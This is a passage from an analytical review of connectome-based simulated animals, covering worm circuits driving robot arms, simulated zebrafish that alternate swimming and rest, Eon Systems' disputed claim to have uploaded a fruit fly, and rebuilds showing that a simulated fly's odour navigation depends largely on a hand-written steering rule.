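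Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Biophysically Detailed C. elegans Circuit as a Task-Agnostic Dynamical Core*, connected the same 136 neurons to a robot arm and kept the synapses fixed. Using demonstrations of each task, they trained only the parts that convert camera images into input for the neurons and neural output into arm movements. In simulation, the system learned to push a coffee cup, use a hammer, open a door and assemble parts. With a real arm, it pushed a cup successfully in 18 of 20 trials.

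The worm circuit seems to have made the arm steadier. When Qian and colleagues disturbed the camera image or moved the objects, the real arm still succeeded in 15 or 16 of 20 trials with the worm circuit, and in fewer than half with other networks in its place. But none of the replacements was a shuffled worm circuit, so the test doesn't show that the worm's particular connections were responsible. What the circuit steers towards depends on the equipment and training around it. It approaches food in one program and opens doors in another, much as Dennett's thermostat could regulate a train.

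### Zebrafish that give up and try again

In *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents* (2025), Keller, Tornell and colleagues trained simulated zebrafish on a reward that depends on the animal's own expectations. They wanted to reproduce an experiment by Yu Mu and colleagues, who held zebrafish larvae still in front of moving stripes, so that swimming no longer changed what the fish saw. The fish swam for a while, gave up, and later tried again. Mu and colleagues found that some neurons signal each failed attempt to swim, and that support cells called astrocytes add up these signals and eventually suppress swimming.

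The simulated fish has a body of six segments and a general-purpose network with memory, not a zebrafish connectome. It first trained in water where swimming worked, with a reward for holding its position against a current and resting once it had done so. Meanwhile, it learned to predict what it would sense after each movement. Keller and colleagues froze these predictions, fixed the fish's head in place, and let it learn a second set of predictions in the new conditions. At each step t, its reward was

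rₜ = |Mₜ − mₜ| − λ‖aₜ‖².

The terms are:

- mₜ is the mismatch between the old and new predictions. It is large when the fish swims, because the old predictions assume that swimming will move it, and small when the fish rests.
- Mₜ is a running average of the mismatch.
- The vertical bars remove any minus sign, so the fish earns reward when the mismatch is either above or below its average.
- λ‖aₜ‖² is the cost of effort. It adds up the squares of the commands to the joints and multiplies the total by a constant, λ.

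The average follows Mₜ = (1 − γ)Mₜ₋₁ + γmₜ. Keller and colleagues set γ to 0.99, which makes the average almost equal to the latest mismatch, mₜ, so they may have swapped the two weights by mistake.

Suppose that the average changes slowly, that the mismatch is 1 during swimming and 0 during rest, and that effort carries no penalty. After a long swim, the average is close to 1, so more swimming earns almost no reward. If the fish stops, it earns nearly 1 at first, then less and less as the average falls. Once the average is close to 0, it can earn more by swimming again. The fish therefore earns the most by alternating between swimming and resting, which the simulated fish learned to do. Agents with four other intrinsic rewards, including one for encountering surprises, eventually became either always active or always passive.

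The reward is called intrinsic because it comes from the fish's predictions, but Keller and colleagues chose the formula. They picked a symmetrical function (the vertical bars in the formula) to encourage the fish to keep returning to swimming. Their earlier reward for resting also shaped the expectations that the formula uses.

Keller and colleagues then compared the trained network with recordings of about 130,000 neurons and 130,000 astrocytes in living fish, pairing each cell with the artificial unit whose activity matched it best. The match was almost as close as the match between one living fish and another. This is more direct evidence of a link with the animal than similar-looking movement. However, the mismatch and its running average closely resemble the failure signals and their accumulation that Mu and colleagues had already found. Keller and colleagues argue that the network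 must track both the mismatch and its average to predict its reward. The comparison also covers only the periods around the switches between swimming and resting, when brain activity is very similar across fish.

If the network tracks these quantities, it may represent something close to what the reward measured. To find out whether this works as an internal goal, researchers could change the activity of the relevant units and see whether the simulated fish gives up earlier or later. Mu and colleagues did experiments of this kind on astrocytes in living fish, whereas Keller and colleagues compared patterns of activity. Giving up presumably helps a living fish by saving energy. The simulated fish is penalized for effort, but it has no energy store to run down.

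### Can training stand in for evolution and development?

Defenders of training can point out that a living fly's abilities depend on more than its wiring. Evolution favoured ancestors whose nervous systems worked, and development set the strengths of each fly's synapses. A modeller has to set those strengths too, and searching for values that let the body move like a fly seems better than guessing.

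In *FlyCNS*, Zhang, Lin and Lu (2026) say that evolution provides a way of organising information and training provides the task. They used the female fly brain-and-cord map to estimate how a simulated four-legged robot should divide its messages between those from the legs to a central controller and those in the other direction. They used the resulting split, about 55% and 45%, as a weak preference during training. With communication limited to about a quarter of the maximum, the robot scored 0.88 for following movement commands. A robot that learned to divide its messages without this preference scored between 0.44 and 0.77, depending on the commands. The fly map was useful, but it contributed only this ratio, and the commands came from people.

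Training can also produce something like an animal's own solution. Wang-Chen and Ramdya describe a virtual rat that Diego Aldarondo and colleagues trained to copy recorded movements. Activity in its artificial network predicted activity in two movement-related areas of real rats' brains, even though the network wasn't trained to match brain activity. This gives some support to using training to fill in what a brain map leaves out.

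But networks that work differently can perform equally well, as Albantakis's animats did. For instance, FlyGM treats glutamate as excitatory, while Shiu and colleagues treat it as inhibitory. FlyGM's ability to walk doesn't show that its choice is right, because training may have made up for a wrong one. Wang-Chen and Ramdya warn that simulations easily produce plausible results, which can give researchers false confidence. They think modellers shouldn't adjust biological quantities such as neural connections just to make a simulation perform better.

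Evolution also selects for traits that imitation training does not. A mutation that made real flies ignore sugar would soon disappear because those flies would starve, but Vaxenburg and colleagues' simulated fly would lose no reward if a change made it ignore sugar. Training can therefore coordinate the simulated fly's six legs, as evolution did for real flies, without giving it any of their appetites.

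On the selected-effects account, training might still give the controller functions. Its settings have their values because they produced more reward than the alternatives, which is a history of selection, although a short one. Their function would be to keep the body on a recorded path, even if that path took a hungry fly past its food without stopping to eat.

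## A company's claim to have uploaded a fly, and the worm-brain experiment that answered it

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, published a video of a simulated fly walking across sand towards some slices of banana. Dust gathers on the fly, so it stops to groom itself, then walks on and starts to eat. Beside it, a cloud of dots in the shape of a fly's brain flickers.

Alex Wissner-Gross, one of the company's founders, called this the first whole-brain emulation to have a body and produce several behaviours. Michael Andregg, the chief executive, went further in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), describing the result as "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". He credited this to the map of connections, the synapse counts, the signs of the neurons, and the simple model neuron that Shiu and colleagues had used. If he was right, the interest in banana came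 from the fly whose brain was mapped.

Andregg didn't explain what the 91% measured. In The Verge's article *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), Alexander Bates, who led the work on the female brain-and-cord map, complained that the company's later technical post didn't either. The figure is probably the share of predictions that Shiu and colleagues' model got right in 2024, since that was also 91% and Philip Shiu now works at Eon. But that model had no body, so its score doesn't measure how closely the fly in the video behaves like a living one.

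### Where each pursuit came from

Two days after Andregg's announcement, Eon Systems described its methods in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Its engineers had combined parts that other researchers had already published. The brain is Shiu and colleagues' model. The body, NeuroMechFly, has 87 joints and is based on an X-ray scan of a fly. The program calculates 15 milliseconds of brain activity, then 15 milliseconds of movement, and passes the results back and forth. The engineers concede that this exchange may be too slow for some behaviours.

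The map covers only the brain, so the simulation has no nerve cord to operate the legs. Eon reads the activity of a few descending neurons and the proboscis motor neurons, and uses it to switch on and steer ready-made movement controllers.

| What the fly seems to do | Input that Eon supplied | Neurons that Eon read | What moves the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for food | Invisible taste cues | DNa01 and DNa02 for turning, oDN1 for speed | A controller that had learned to imitate walking flies |
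| Clean off dust | "Virtual dust" that activates touch neurons on the antennae | Descending neurons for grooming the antennae | A grooming controller |
| Eat | Contact with sugar, which activates taste neurons | MN9, the proboscis motor neuron | A feeding movement |

In Eon's video, the fly's wiring determines how the input affects the neurons that Eon reads. Dust on the antennae leads to grooming rather than feeding because of connections in the scanned fly, and Shiu and colleagues had confirmed part of that pathway in living flies. But the engineers added the dust and chose which neurons it would affect, and the controller produces the brushing movements.

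The engineers contributed even more to the fly's search for food. Flies taste by contact, so this one could not taste the banana from across the sand, and whoever placed the taste cues largely determined where it would go. The engineers also set by hand how strongly a stimulus drives the sensory neurons and how much a steering neuron turns the body, choices they call somewhat arbitrary. In Eon's fly, the rule that connects the steering neuron to the controller also sets the direction of the turn, which hides an error the network might otherwise produce. When Minnick and colleagues let their network control the legs, activating its steering neurons turned the fly the wrong way.

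Eon describes foraging as goal-directed behaviour in which the simulated fly wanders until it detects a food cue, but it isn't clear why the fly starts walking. The neurons in Shiu and colleagues' model are silent until something excites them, so a fly that has tasted nothing yet would probably stand still unless an engineer supplied a signal to walk or the controller made it walk by default. In a living fly, hunger can start the search for food.

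Eon models the fly's vision with a second network that Janne Lappalainen and colleagues developed in 2024. It calculates how the visual neurons would respond to input from the simulated eyes, and Eon feeds the result into the brain model. The engineers call this activity "decorative" because it barely affects what the fly does. According to the Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the flickering brain beside the fly in the video shows the output of this visual network. If so, the brain activity that viewers saw had almost no influence on the fly's behavior.

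Sources disagree about how Eon joined the brain to the body. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the company used deep reinforcement learning. Eon Systems says that its engineers set the links by hand and slightly changed existing walking controllers, which had learned by imitation. The company's account is the better source because it is more detailed and comes from the people who built the system. The disagreement may be partly about terms, since imitation learning can also use a reward.

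### A script with three rules

Suppose that someone removed the brain model and gave the same body these instructions:

1. If there is dust, groom.
2. If there is sugar, feed.
3. Otherwise walk, and turn towards the stronger taste.

Critics of the demonstration object that a script like this could produce much the same video. Unlike a cartoon fly, the scripted fly would go to the new place if someone moved the banana and its taste cues. This goal-like behaviour doesn't require any part of a fly's brain.

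The Carboncopies Foundation, which works towards brain emulation, gives two reasons why the video can't rule this out. First, the body can hide the brain's failures, because a controller that can already balance and step will turn even a noisy or badly timed command into a tidy step. Second, the fly faces its tasks one at a time, so there may never be more than one sensible thing for it to do. Srinivas Turaga, who leads a research group at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network might produce a walking fly if someone connected it to this body in the same way.

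The brain model and the script would behave differently in situations the script's author hadn't considered. If dust landed on the fly while it was eating, the script would follow whichever rule came first. The network would produce a response nobody had written, and researchers could compare it with what living flies do. They could also add a bitter taste to the sugar. Bitter input suppresses feeding in Shiu and colleagues' model, but the scripted fly would keep eating unless somebody added a fourth rule.

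Outsiders couldn't run these tests when the video appeared. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had released code for the brain model, which was based on the 2024 work, but not the code that connected it to the body. Without that code, nobody else could also shuffle the connections and see whether the fly still reached its banana.

### Uploading by degrees

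Eon Systems concedes many of these points. Its engineers write that hunger, fullness, arousal, hormones and learning are largely missing from the model. They also say that the few neurons they read can't cover everything a fly does, and that the demonstration doesn't prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full range of behaviour. Andregg had already mentioned that nobody had scanned the body and that the simulated fly can't form long-term memories. Shiu told The Transmitter that the simulation wasn't a full copy of a fly, and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

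In *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, The Verge's reporter put the experts' criticisms to Andregg. He agreed that the system wasn't a perfect replica but kept the word "uploaded", saying that uploading has different levels. He also said that the team thought the fly was conscious in a limited sense.

Grading copies by level is reasonable, and Zanichelli and colleagues, for example, grade brain models on seven separate dimensions. But if any partial copy counts as an upload, then Shiu and colleagues' model was one in 2024, before it had a body, and so is every other network that uses some measured connections. A copy could also include nearly every neuron and connection and still leave out hunger, so a high level of copying needn't preserve any particular goal.

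It is also hard to say which fly Eon partly uploaded. The brain's wiring came from one fly and the body from a scan of another. The visual network came from a template of the circuits that repeat across the eye, which Lappalainen and colleagues trained on a task. The philosopher Jonathan Birch told The Verge that nobody should speak of an "uploaded animal" at all, because emulating a brain leaves out the rest of the animal.

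### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) answered the upload claim by giving a simulated fly a worm's brain. They had started the project the previous December, according to The Transmitter, and hurried to finish a first version when Eon's video came out.

Their worm brain contains all 302 neurons of *C. elegans*, with connection strengths based on synapse counts. Most of this worm's neurons don't fire spikes, so the activity of the model neurons varies smoothly. The fly body is the one Vaxenburg and colleagues built. Its 148 sensors measure the angles of the legs and body and how fast those angles are changing. Brunton and colleagues fed a random mixture of these readings to each of the worm's 82 sensory neurons. A neuron that detects smells in a living worm might therefore respond to the bend in a fly's leg.

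An artificial neural network called a decoder connects the worm's motor neurons to the fly's legs. It compresses the neurons' activity into 16 numbers and converts these into turning forces for the 42 actuators in the six legs. Reinforcement learning adjusted the decoder until the legs moved like those of flies in recordings, but it didn't change the worm's neural connections or the random sensory wiring.

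The simulated fly walked realistically, with natural joint movements and coordination between its legs. Worms wriggle, and their nervous systems did not evolve to coordinate six legs. A fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. The walking came from the recorded flies, through the decoder. Brunton and colleagues conclude that a model can reproduce an animal's behaviour accurately without reproducing its biology, and they call their own model scientifically meaningless.

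The experiment differs from Eon's demonstration in that Eon's engineers chose their links by hand and used controllers that could already walk, whereas the sphinx's decoder had to learn. One of the paper's reviewers at the journal eLife pointed out that Eon had disclosed too little for anyone to know exactly what the paper was refuting. But both systems contain components outside the connectome that can make a body walk like a fly, whatever the connectome contributes.

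### The missing control

eLife published the paper in August 2026 with three reviews and an assessment that judged the evidence for its basic claim "solid". The reviewers still thought that Brunton and colleagues had left out an important test. The paper asserts that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain equally well, because the decoder does all the learning, but its authors didn't try one. The first reviewer asked them to shuffle the worm's connections, or to substitute a random network or some simpler system.

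The other two reviewers suspected that the worm's wiring might have helped. A crawling worm bends from side to side in a regular rhythm, and walking is also rhythmic, so the decoder could have converted a rhythm generated by the worm's circuits into steps. The third reviewer thought that such a model would be a poor emulation of a fly but not a meaningless one, since a living fly's nerve cord also has to turn a simple rhythm into coordinated leg movements. Brunton and colleagues attribute the rhythm in the worm's neurons to signals from the stepping legs. They could check this by cutting off those signals and seeing whether the rhythm continued.

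The missing control matters more for claims about the worm than for claims about the fly. Comparing the worm brain with a shuffled version would show whether the worm's particular connections contributed anything to the walking, perhaps a rhythm. Whatever the result, a simulated fly would still have walked realistically without any of a fly's wiring, which was the main point of the experiment. The third reviewer also doubted that the method would work as easily for behaviour that isn't rhythmic, such as navigating by sight. The sphinx didn't test this, because it imitated recorded walking and had no food to look for.

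Any such control would have to be fair, as Dhiman (2026) found in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*. Dhiman trained a model of the fly's visual system to report which way an edge was moving. After five training steps, the real wiring had an error of 0.51 and a random network had an error of 0.70. But both had started from settings that earlier training had fitted to the real wiring. When both started from the same untrained settings, the difference disappeared. The real wiring still had slightly lower activity, but this advantage also disappeared when Dhiman compared it with a rewired network in which every neuron kept its number of connections.

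That second comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the rewiring changed at most about a third of the connections. The tests also covered only the first ten training steps. The lesson for the sphinx is that each shuffled worm brain would need its own decoder, trained from scratch, because one trained on the real worm brain would probably fail with any other.

### A feature that rewired networks don't reproduce

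The third reviewer also asked how Brunton and colleagues could have discovered that their model was useless if they hadn't made it absurd on purpose. The walking might have looked the same with a fly's brain and sensible sensory wiring.

Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) offer a partial answer in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* They simulated the leg circuits from maps of two male flies, using about 10,000 neurons from each, with no body or trained parts. They activated DNg100, a pair of descending neurons that start forward walking, and recorded the motor neurons. Then they did the same with dozens of rewired networks, some of which kept much of the original structure. They tried 132 combinations of settings for every network so that tuning would not favor the real wiring.

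They measured how well each network made opposing muscles take turns. A leg joint has some muscles that bend it and others that straighten it, and there were 20 such pairs of muscle groups. The score was

S = (1/20) × the sum of Gₚ × (−ρₚ) over all pairs p,

where ρₚ is the correlation between the activity of the two groups, and Gₚ is 1 if both groups were active enough to count and 0 if they weren't. When the muscles alternate, the correlation is negative and S is positive. When they pull against each other at the same time, S is negative.

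Rhythm was common among the rewired networks. At their best settings, 19 of 40 rewired versions of one map and 8 of 30 versions of the other were more rhythmic than the real wiring. Muñoz Arias had found that shuffling mostly abolished the leg rhythm. Guan and colleagues may have got a different result because they searched for the best settings separately for each network. Coordination was much rarer. The real networks scored 0.31 and 0.17 for coordination, and the best rewired versions scored only about 0.15 and 0.08.

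Guan and colleagues traced this to a wiring pattern in which neurons that drive one muscle group tend to suppress the opposing group. In the model, each neuron either excites or inhibits everything it connects to, so it must act through another neuron to produce one of these two effects. When the researchers swapped inputs between opposing groups, the score fell below zero, although the motor neurons stayed active and rhythmic. Swapping inputs within a group had little effect.

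These results make the worm's rhythms less impressive, since so many networks oscillate when something drives them. They also suggest that a better test than realistic walking is whether the real wiring produces a feature that rewired networks don't, before training can add it. However, the differences were smaller with the second map, and the real wiring lost its advantage over some of the rewired networks in earlier simulations that treated glutamate as excitatory.

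### What fly-like behaviour can show

Later in 2026, people used the newly released male connectome to make simulated flies that played the video games Beat Saber and Doom. Mineault examined the demonstrations and found that most had no complete loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had trained so heavily on one song that it couldn't play others, and it made little use of what it saw. Some projects trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, and Mineault writes that in those "the connectome is beside the point". Real flies do like fruit, but the video of Eon's fly is no better evidence of an inherited wish for banana than the Beat Saber demonstration is of an inherited wish to hit blocks in time to music.

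How far a behaviour supports the idea that a tendency came from the animal's wiring depends on a ratio:

P(behaviour | the wiring supplied the tendency) ÷ P(behaviour | something else did).

If the ratio is close to 1, seeing the behaviour should hardly change anyone's mind. The ratio is close to 1 for realistic walking with a trained decoder, because the sphinx walked realistically with the wrong animal's brain. It is also close to 1 for Eon's fly reaching its food, because a short script would get the fly there too. A ratio close to 1 doesn't show that the wiring contributed nothing to Eon's fly. The path from the antennae to the grooming neurons did come from a real fly, but people know that from studying the network and the animal, not from watching the video.

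The alternating muscles in Guan and colleagues' simulations are better evidence, because none of the rewired networks alternated as well. But the wiring there supplies only a way of moving, and a fly needs the same leg movements to approach a banana as to leave one. To show that it had inherited a goal, a simulated fly would have to choose between outcomes as living flies do, without the interface or the training having determined the choice. Simulated flies with rewired brains would also have to choose differently. Eon's engineers could start by putting sugar and dust in front of their fly at the same time and comparing its choice with those of several simulated flies with shuffled brains.

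## A simulated fly that finds odours, and the rebuild that traced its success to a written rule

Minnick and colleagues, unlike Eon, compared their simulated fly with rewired ones, which missed most of the odour sources. In October 2026 they concluded that the navigation "comes from the measured wiring". A month later, Muñoz Arias, who had rebuilt the experiment, concluded that it came from a rule the fly's designers had written by hand. Both are partly right, since the fly fails if it loses either the wiring or the rule. But only the wiring's contribution can be replaced by a single fixed number.

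### From an odour to a turn

The program repeats one cycle every 50 milliseconds of simulated time. It starts with the strength of the odour at the fly's head, which falls with the square of the distance from each source. Each side of the head has two sensors, one on the antenna and one on a smaller organ near the mouth. The program averages them, giving the antenna nine times as much weight. If the results are L for the left and R for the right, the relative difference between the sides is

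d = (L − R) ÷ (the average of L and R).

The program uses d in two separate ways. One goes through the network. The smell receptors on the left fire at 120 + 80d spikes per second and those on the right at 120 − 80d. Activity spreads from them to the mushroom body, and the program counts the spikes of its 104 output neurons. It then calculates the valence,

v = (A − B) ÷ 37.35,

where A is the number of spikes from output neurons that drive approach and B the number from those that drive avoidance. The program keeps v between −1.5 and 1.5. In the intact network, A is about 103 and B about 50, so v is about 1.4.

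The other use of d bypasses the network. The program calculates

β = −500d and e = tanh(β²) × (the sign of β).

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the size of e, written |e|, says how strongly to turn. Its sign records which side has more odour. If v is positive, the program multiplies the step size of the three legs on the side with more odour by

1 − 0.8 × |e| × |v|,

but never by less than 0.3. Shorter steps on that side turn the fly towards the odour. If v is negative, the program shortens the steps on the other side instead, and the fly turns away.

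Suppose the odour is slightly stronger on the left, with L = 1.001 and R = 0.999, so that d is 0.002.

1. The left receptors fire at 120.16 spikes per second and the right ones at 119.84.
2. β is −1, so |e| is tanh(1), or about 0.76.
3. With the intact network's valence of 1.41, the multiplier is 1 − 0.8 × 0.76 × 1.41, or about 0.14. The program raises this to the minimum of 0.3.
4. The left legs take steps 30% of their usual size, and the fly turns sharply left.

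In the rewired network, v averaged 0.11. The multiplier would then be 0.93, and the fly would hardly turn.

In this example, the network receives almost no information about where the odour is. During the cycle, the left receptors would produce about 24 more spikes than the right ones, out of nearly 18,000, and chance usually causes a bigger difference. This random variation doesn't affect the rule, because it uses the exact values of L and R.

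A second rule steers the fly away from walls. When a wall darkens one eye, the program reduces the odour turn and shortens the steps on the opposite side. The network can influence the direction of this turn through DNa02, a pair of steering neurons, but people wrote the rest of the rule. The fly's detours around walls, which look like persistence, therefore depend on this rule too. When Minnick and colleagues set the visual signal to zero in an arena with three sources behind a wall, the fly spent most of the run against the wall and reached 0.3 sources on average.

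### Removing the wiring, and putting back one number

Minnick and colleagues tested 20 simulated flies, which differed only in their random input and starting conditions. Each fly had 20 seconds in each of nine arenas, which contained 32 odour sources in total. When a fly came within 2.5 millimetres of a source, the program switched that source off. This is why the fly moves on to the next source, since nothing in its network registers that it has succeeded.

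The intact fly reached an average of 30.25 odour sources and the rewired fly 5.80. A fly without a mushroom body reached 3.45, and a point wandering at random at the same speed reached 2.20. The worst intact fly reached 27, while the best rewired one reached 11. A program that was given the position of every source and moved straight towards the nearest one reached 29 if walls stopped it and 32 if it could slide along them.

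In the arena with three sources behind a wall, the researchers then ignored the network's valence and fixed v at a value they chose.

| Network | Valence | Sources reached, of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | From the network | 3.00 |
| Intact | Fixed at 0 | 0.00 |
| No mushroom body | From the network | 0.00 |
| No mushroom body | Fixed at 0.7 | 3.00 |
| No mushroom body | Fixed at 1.44 | 3.00 |
| Rewired | From the network | 0.10 |
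| Rewired | Fixed at 1.44 | 2.55 |

A fly with no mushroom body thus performed perfectly once it had the right valence, and an intact fly without that valence walked normally but found nothing. The valence didn't have to be exact, because when the odour difference is large enough to make |e| equal to 1, any valence above 0.875 shortens the steps to the same minimum, and 0.7 shortens them almost as much.

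The rewired fly didn't recover completely. Its leg motor neurons fired at about two-thirds of the intact fly's rate, and fixing the valence did not change that, so the wiring also affects how vigorously the fly walks. Damage elsewhere in the network mattered much less than damage to the mushroom body. When the researchers removed the same number of neurons at random, the fly still reached an average of 2.55 of the three sources.

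In a further test, Minnick and colleagues recorded the leg commands from a successful run, turned the fly by 30 degrees at the start, and replayed the commands without using its senses. These flies reached 2% of the sources, compared with 94% for flies that started at the same angle and could respond to what they sensed. So the fly doesn't succeed by following a fixed path that happens to pass the sources. The test doesn't show whether the steering comes from the wiring or the rule, because a fly that steered by the rule alone would also miss if it had to repeat old commands from a new angle. Minnick and colleagues also say that the result holds "whatever the origin of the commands".

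They are also careful in their discussion, where they write that the two hand-written rules "set the scope of the embodied claims". The comparisons with rewired and damaged networks test the valence that the wiring supplies to the odour rule. The runs with a fixed valence do not show that the wiring computes the turn. This claim is narrower than saying that the navigation comes from the wiring, and their evidence supports it much better.

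### The same rule without a brain

Wang-Chen, Stimpfling and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroMechFly v2, simulating embodied sensorimotor control in adult Drosophila*, demonstrated the simulated body with a fly that reached an attractive odour while avoiding two unpleasant ones. The fly had no simulated brain. Its controller compared the odours on the two sides of the head and weighted attractive and unpleasant ones with opposite signs.

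A tutorial for the same software, Wang-Chen's *Olfaction basics*, gives the code for a "simple hand-tuned controller" that brings the fly to a source 24 millimetres away in about two and a half seconds. The code has the same −500, 0.8, tanh of a square and sensor weighting as Minnick and colleagues' rule, and it also updates every 50 milliseconds. If v is 1, their formula becomes the tutorial's, apart from a slightly different minimum step size. In the tutorial, the programmer makes an odour attractive by typing −500 or unpleasant by typing +80. Minnick and colleagues kept the steering but used the network to determine whether an odour attracts the fly.

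Machines even simpler than the simulated fly can show goal-like behaviour, such as appearing to seek odours. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined small vehicles whose sensors connect directly to their motors. *Braitenberg Vehicles as Computational Tools for Research in Neuroscience* describes one, modelled on the adult fly, that needs only two connections. Each runs from a chemical sensor to the motor on the opposite side, which speeds up when the sensor detects odour. The vehicle steers towards stronger odour, but because odour also makes it faster, it shoots past the source and spirals.

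### The rebuild

Muñoz Arias rebuilt the loop from the published description and ran 20 flies in nine arenas, again with 32 sources. He repeated the original conditions and also tried switching off the odour rule and fixing the valence at +1 for all three networks.

| Condition, female wiring | Original study | Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 30.25 | 22.8 |
| Shuffled | 5.80 | 6.2 |
| No mushroom body | 3.45 | 2.7 |
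| Random walk | 2.20 | 1.9 |
| Intact, odour rule off | – | 1.9 |
| Intact, valence fixed at +1 | – | 23.5 |
| Shuffled, valence fixed at +1 | – | 22.9 |
| No mushroom body, valence fixed at +1 | – | 24.8 |

With the odour rule off, the intact network still produced its full valence, but the fly did no better than a random walk. With the rule on and the valence fixed, the fly did as well with the shuffled network as with the intact one, and slightly better with the network that had no mushroom body. Muñoz Arias concludes that the wiring affects the result only through the sign and size of one number.

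The rebuild's obvious weakness is its lower score. It reached 71% of the sources, while the original reached 95%. He had decided beforehand that the scores should be within 15 percentage points of each other, but they differed by about 23. The original paper didn't specify some details, including the exact arena layouts, so he had to make his own choices. Someone defending a larger role for the wiring could suggest that the rebuild lost something the original network had.

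That defence is hard to maintain, because the original study contains much the same result. Fixing the valence at zero makes the multiplier 1, which has the same effect as switching the odour rule off. Minnick and colleagues' intact fly found nothing in that condition, and their fly without a mushroom body recovered fully when they supplied the number. The rebuild extends these findings to all nine arenas, and the two studies differ mainly in how they describe them.

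Muñoz Arias also ran the loop with the male wiring, which the original study hadn't used, and the shuffled network beat the intact one by 23.6 sources to 19.7. But he had changed the divisor. For the female, he divided the spike difference by 37.35 for every network, a figure based on the intact network's activity. For the male, he divided by each network's own typical difference, which let the shuffled network keep a valence of 1.27 even if its output neurons fired much less. The choice of divisor was enough to decide whether shuffling seemed to destroy the navigation, but it doesn't explain why the intact male did worse, which might have to do with how the network sets step size or responds to walls.

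He thinks other studies could make the same mistake. Any rule that links a network to a body can turn a single reading from the network into behaviour. Shuffling the network then tests whether that reading survives rather than whether the network has a circuit for navigation. If the shuffled network falls quiet, it will fail the test even if the original never computed where to go.

### How much of a preference the wiring supplied

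The valence is the part of the search most likely to have come from the fly's wiring. It reaches the output neurons through four layers of mapped connections, and it also has a basis in experiments on living flies. In *Mushroom body output neurons encode valence and guide memory-based action selection*, Aso, Sitaraman and colleagues (2014) made particular output neurons sensitive to red light, put groups of about 20 flies in a dark circular arena, and lit two of its quarters. The types of neuron that made flies gather in the light all release either GABA or acetylcholine, and the types that made them leave it all release glutamate.

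Minnick and colleagues used this pattern to label the output neurons, which gave 75 that drive approach, 25 that drive avoidance and four with no label. Because approach neurons outnumber avoidance neurons three to one, a positive valence is easy to get. If all 104 neurons fired equally often and produced the intact network's total of 154 spikes per cycle, the formula would give a valence of about 2, which the program would cut to 1.5. The intact network's actual firing favours approach less than this. The rewired network's valence was low mainly because its output neurons produced only 7.5 spikes per cycle. Shuffling therefore mostly reduced the activity of these neurons rather than upsetting a delicate balance between them.

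The size of the valence also depends on a human choice. The researchers picked the divisor, 37.35, to give the intact fly a valence close to 1.44, the value it had under an earlier version of the formula. The wiring determines how much higher the intact fly's valence is than the rewired fly's, but not where either falls on the scale that the steering rule uses.

It is also doubtful that this is a preference for any particular smell. The arena's odour activates nearly all the smell receptors, probably including those for carbon dioxide. Aso and colleagues found that flies strongly avoided light that activated those receptors. In the network as mapped, the mushroom body stays active without an odour, and its average output hardly varied between runs, so the valence worked almost like a constant. In Minnick and colleagues' version with weakened smell-centre connections, the mushroom body is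 mostly quiet without an odour, and the flies still approached the source. In both versions, weakening certain synapses can make the valence negative, so the fly turns away.

The valence does quite well on the test for an internal goal, since changing it changes what the fly does about the odour. But it doesn't specify an outcome. It is like an air conditioner's heating/cooling switch and fan dial, which determine which way the temperature goes and how fast, while an engineer decided that the machine would act on temperature at all. In the simulated fly, the wiring supplied the direction and strength of a preference, within a scale and labels that people chose. The researchers supplied the rule for acting on that preference, which was to compare the two sides of the head and turn.

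### Letting the wiring steer

The division between wiring and written rule could have been different if the wiring had also computed the turn. Muñoz Arias tested this with his own walking controller, which has no odour rule and turns the fly only when descending neurons on the two sides fire at different rates. The fly reached 5.0 of the 32 sources with the female wiring and 3.9 with the male. The female score beat a random walk, but replaying the fly's recorded commands from a new starting angle did about as well, at 4.4, and the male replay reached 4.9. Any advantage over chance therefore came from the shape of the path, not from smell.

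Part of the steering pathway works. Minnick and colleagues switched off both turning rules and activated DNa01, another steering neuron, while the smell receptors were firing. Activating the left cell turned the body 116 degrees left, and activating the right cell turned it 150 degrees right, as they should. With a rewired network, activating either cell turned it left. The wiring can therefore carry a command to turn. In one limited case it also produced the right command from an odour. When Muñoz Arias put a strong odour next to one antenna, the fly with the male wiring turned towards it, but only after he added another descending neuron, DNb05, to the turning command. A source 15 millimetres away, which made a difference of less than 1% between the two antennae, steered neither the male nor the female.

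The simulation may not have been a fair test of how well the wiring guides a fly to distant odours, because the arenas had no wind. The odours in them only faded with distance. Álvarez-Salvado, Licata and colleagues (2018), in *Elementary sensory-motor transformations underlying olfactory navigation in walking fruit-flies*, found that walking flies run upwind when they meet an odour and search the area when they lose it. The flies sense the wind with touch-sensitive neurons in their antennae.

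In living flies, the mushroom body doesn't seem to compute the turn either. Aso and colleagues concluded that its output neurons convey how good or bad a stimulus is without specifying movements. *Neural circuit mechanisms for transforming learned olfactory valences into wind-oriented movement* identifies a cluster of neurons that receive signals from the output neurons and can make a fly steer upwind. Blocking these neurons made flies run upwind less towards an odour they had learned to associate with a reward. A better test of the simulated fly would add wind, remove the odour rule, and check whether these neurons could turn the body.

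## Hunger, learning and goal signals in living flies, and what the simulations keep of them

Minnick and colleagues' simulated fly was as strongly attracted to its last odour source as to its first. A living fly's response to food odour depends on how recently it has eaten, and researchers have traced part of this dependence to particular neurons. They have also found neurons that encode the direction a fly is trying to walk. Both kinds of neuron appear in the connectomes, so we can ask whether they function the same way in a simulation.

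### Hunger and the memory of sugar

Researchers teach flies that an odour predicts sugar by starving them and then presenting the odour and sugar together. *Neural basis of hunger-driven behaviour in Drosophila*, a review, explains that the trained flies later approach the odour only when they are hungry. Eating doesn't erase the memory. *A neural circuit mechanism integrating motivational state with memory expression in Drosophila* (Krashes, DasGupta and colleagues, 2009) showed that changing the activity of a few neurons could make fed flies use it.

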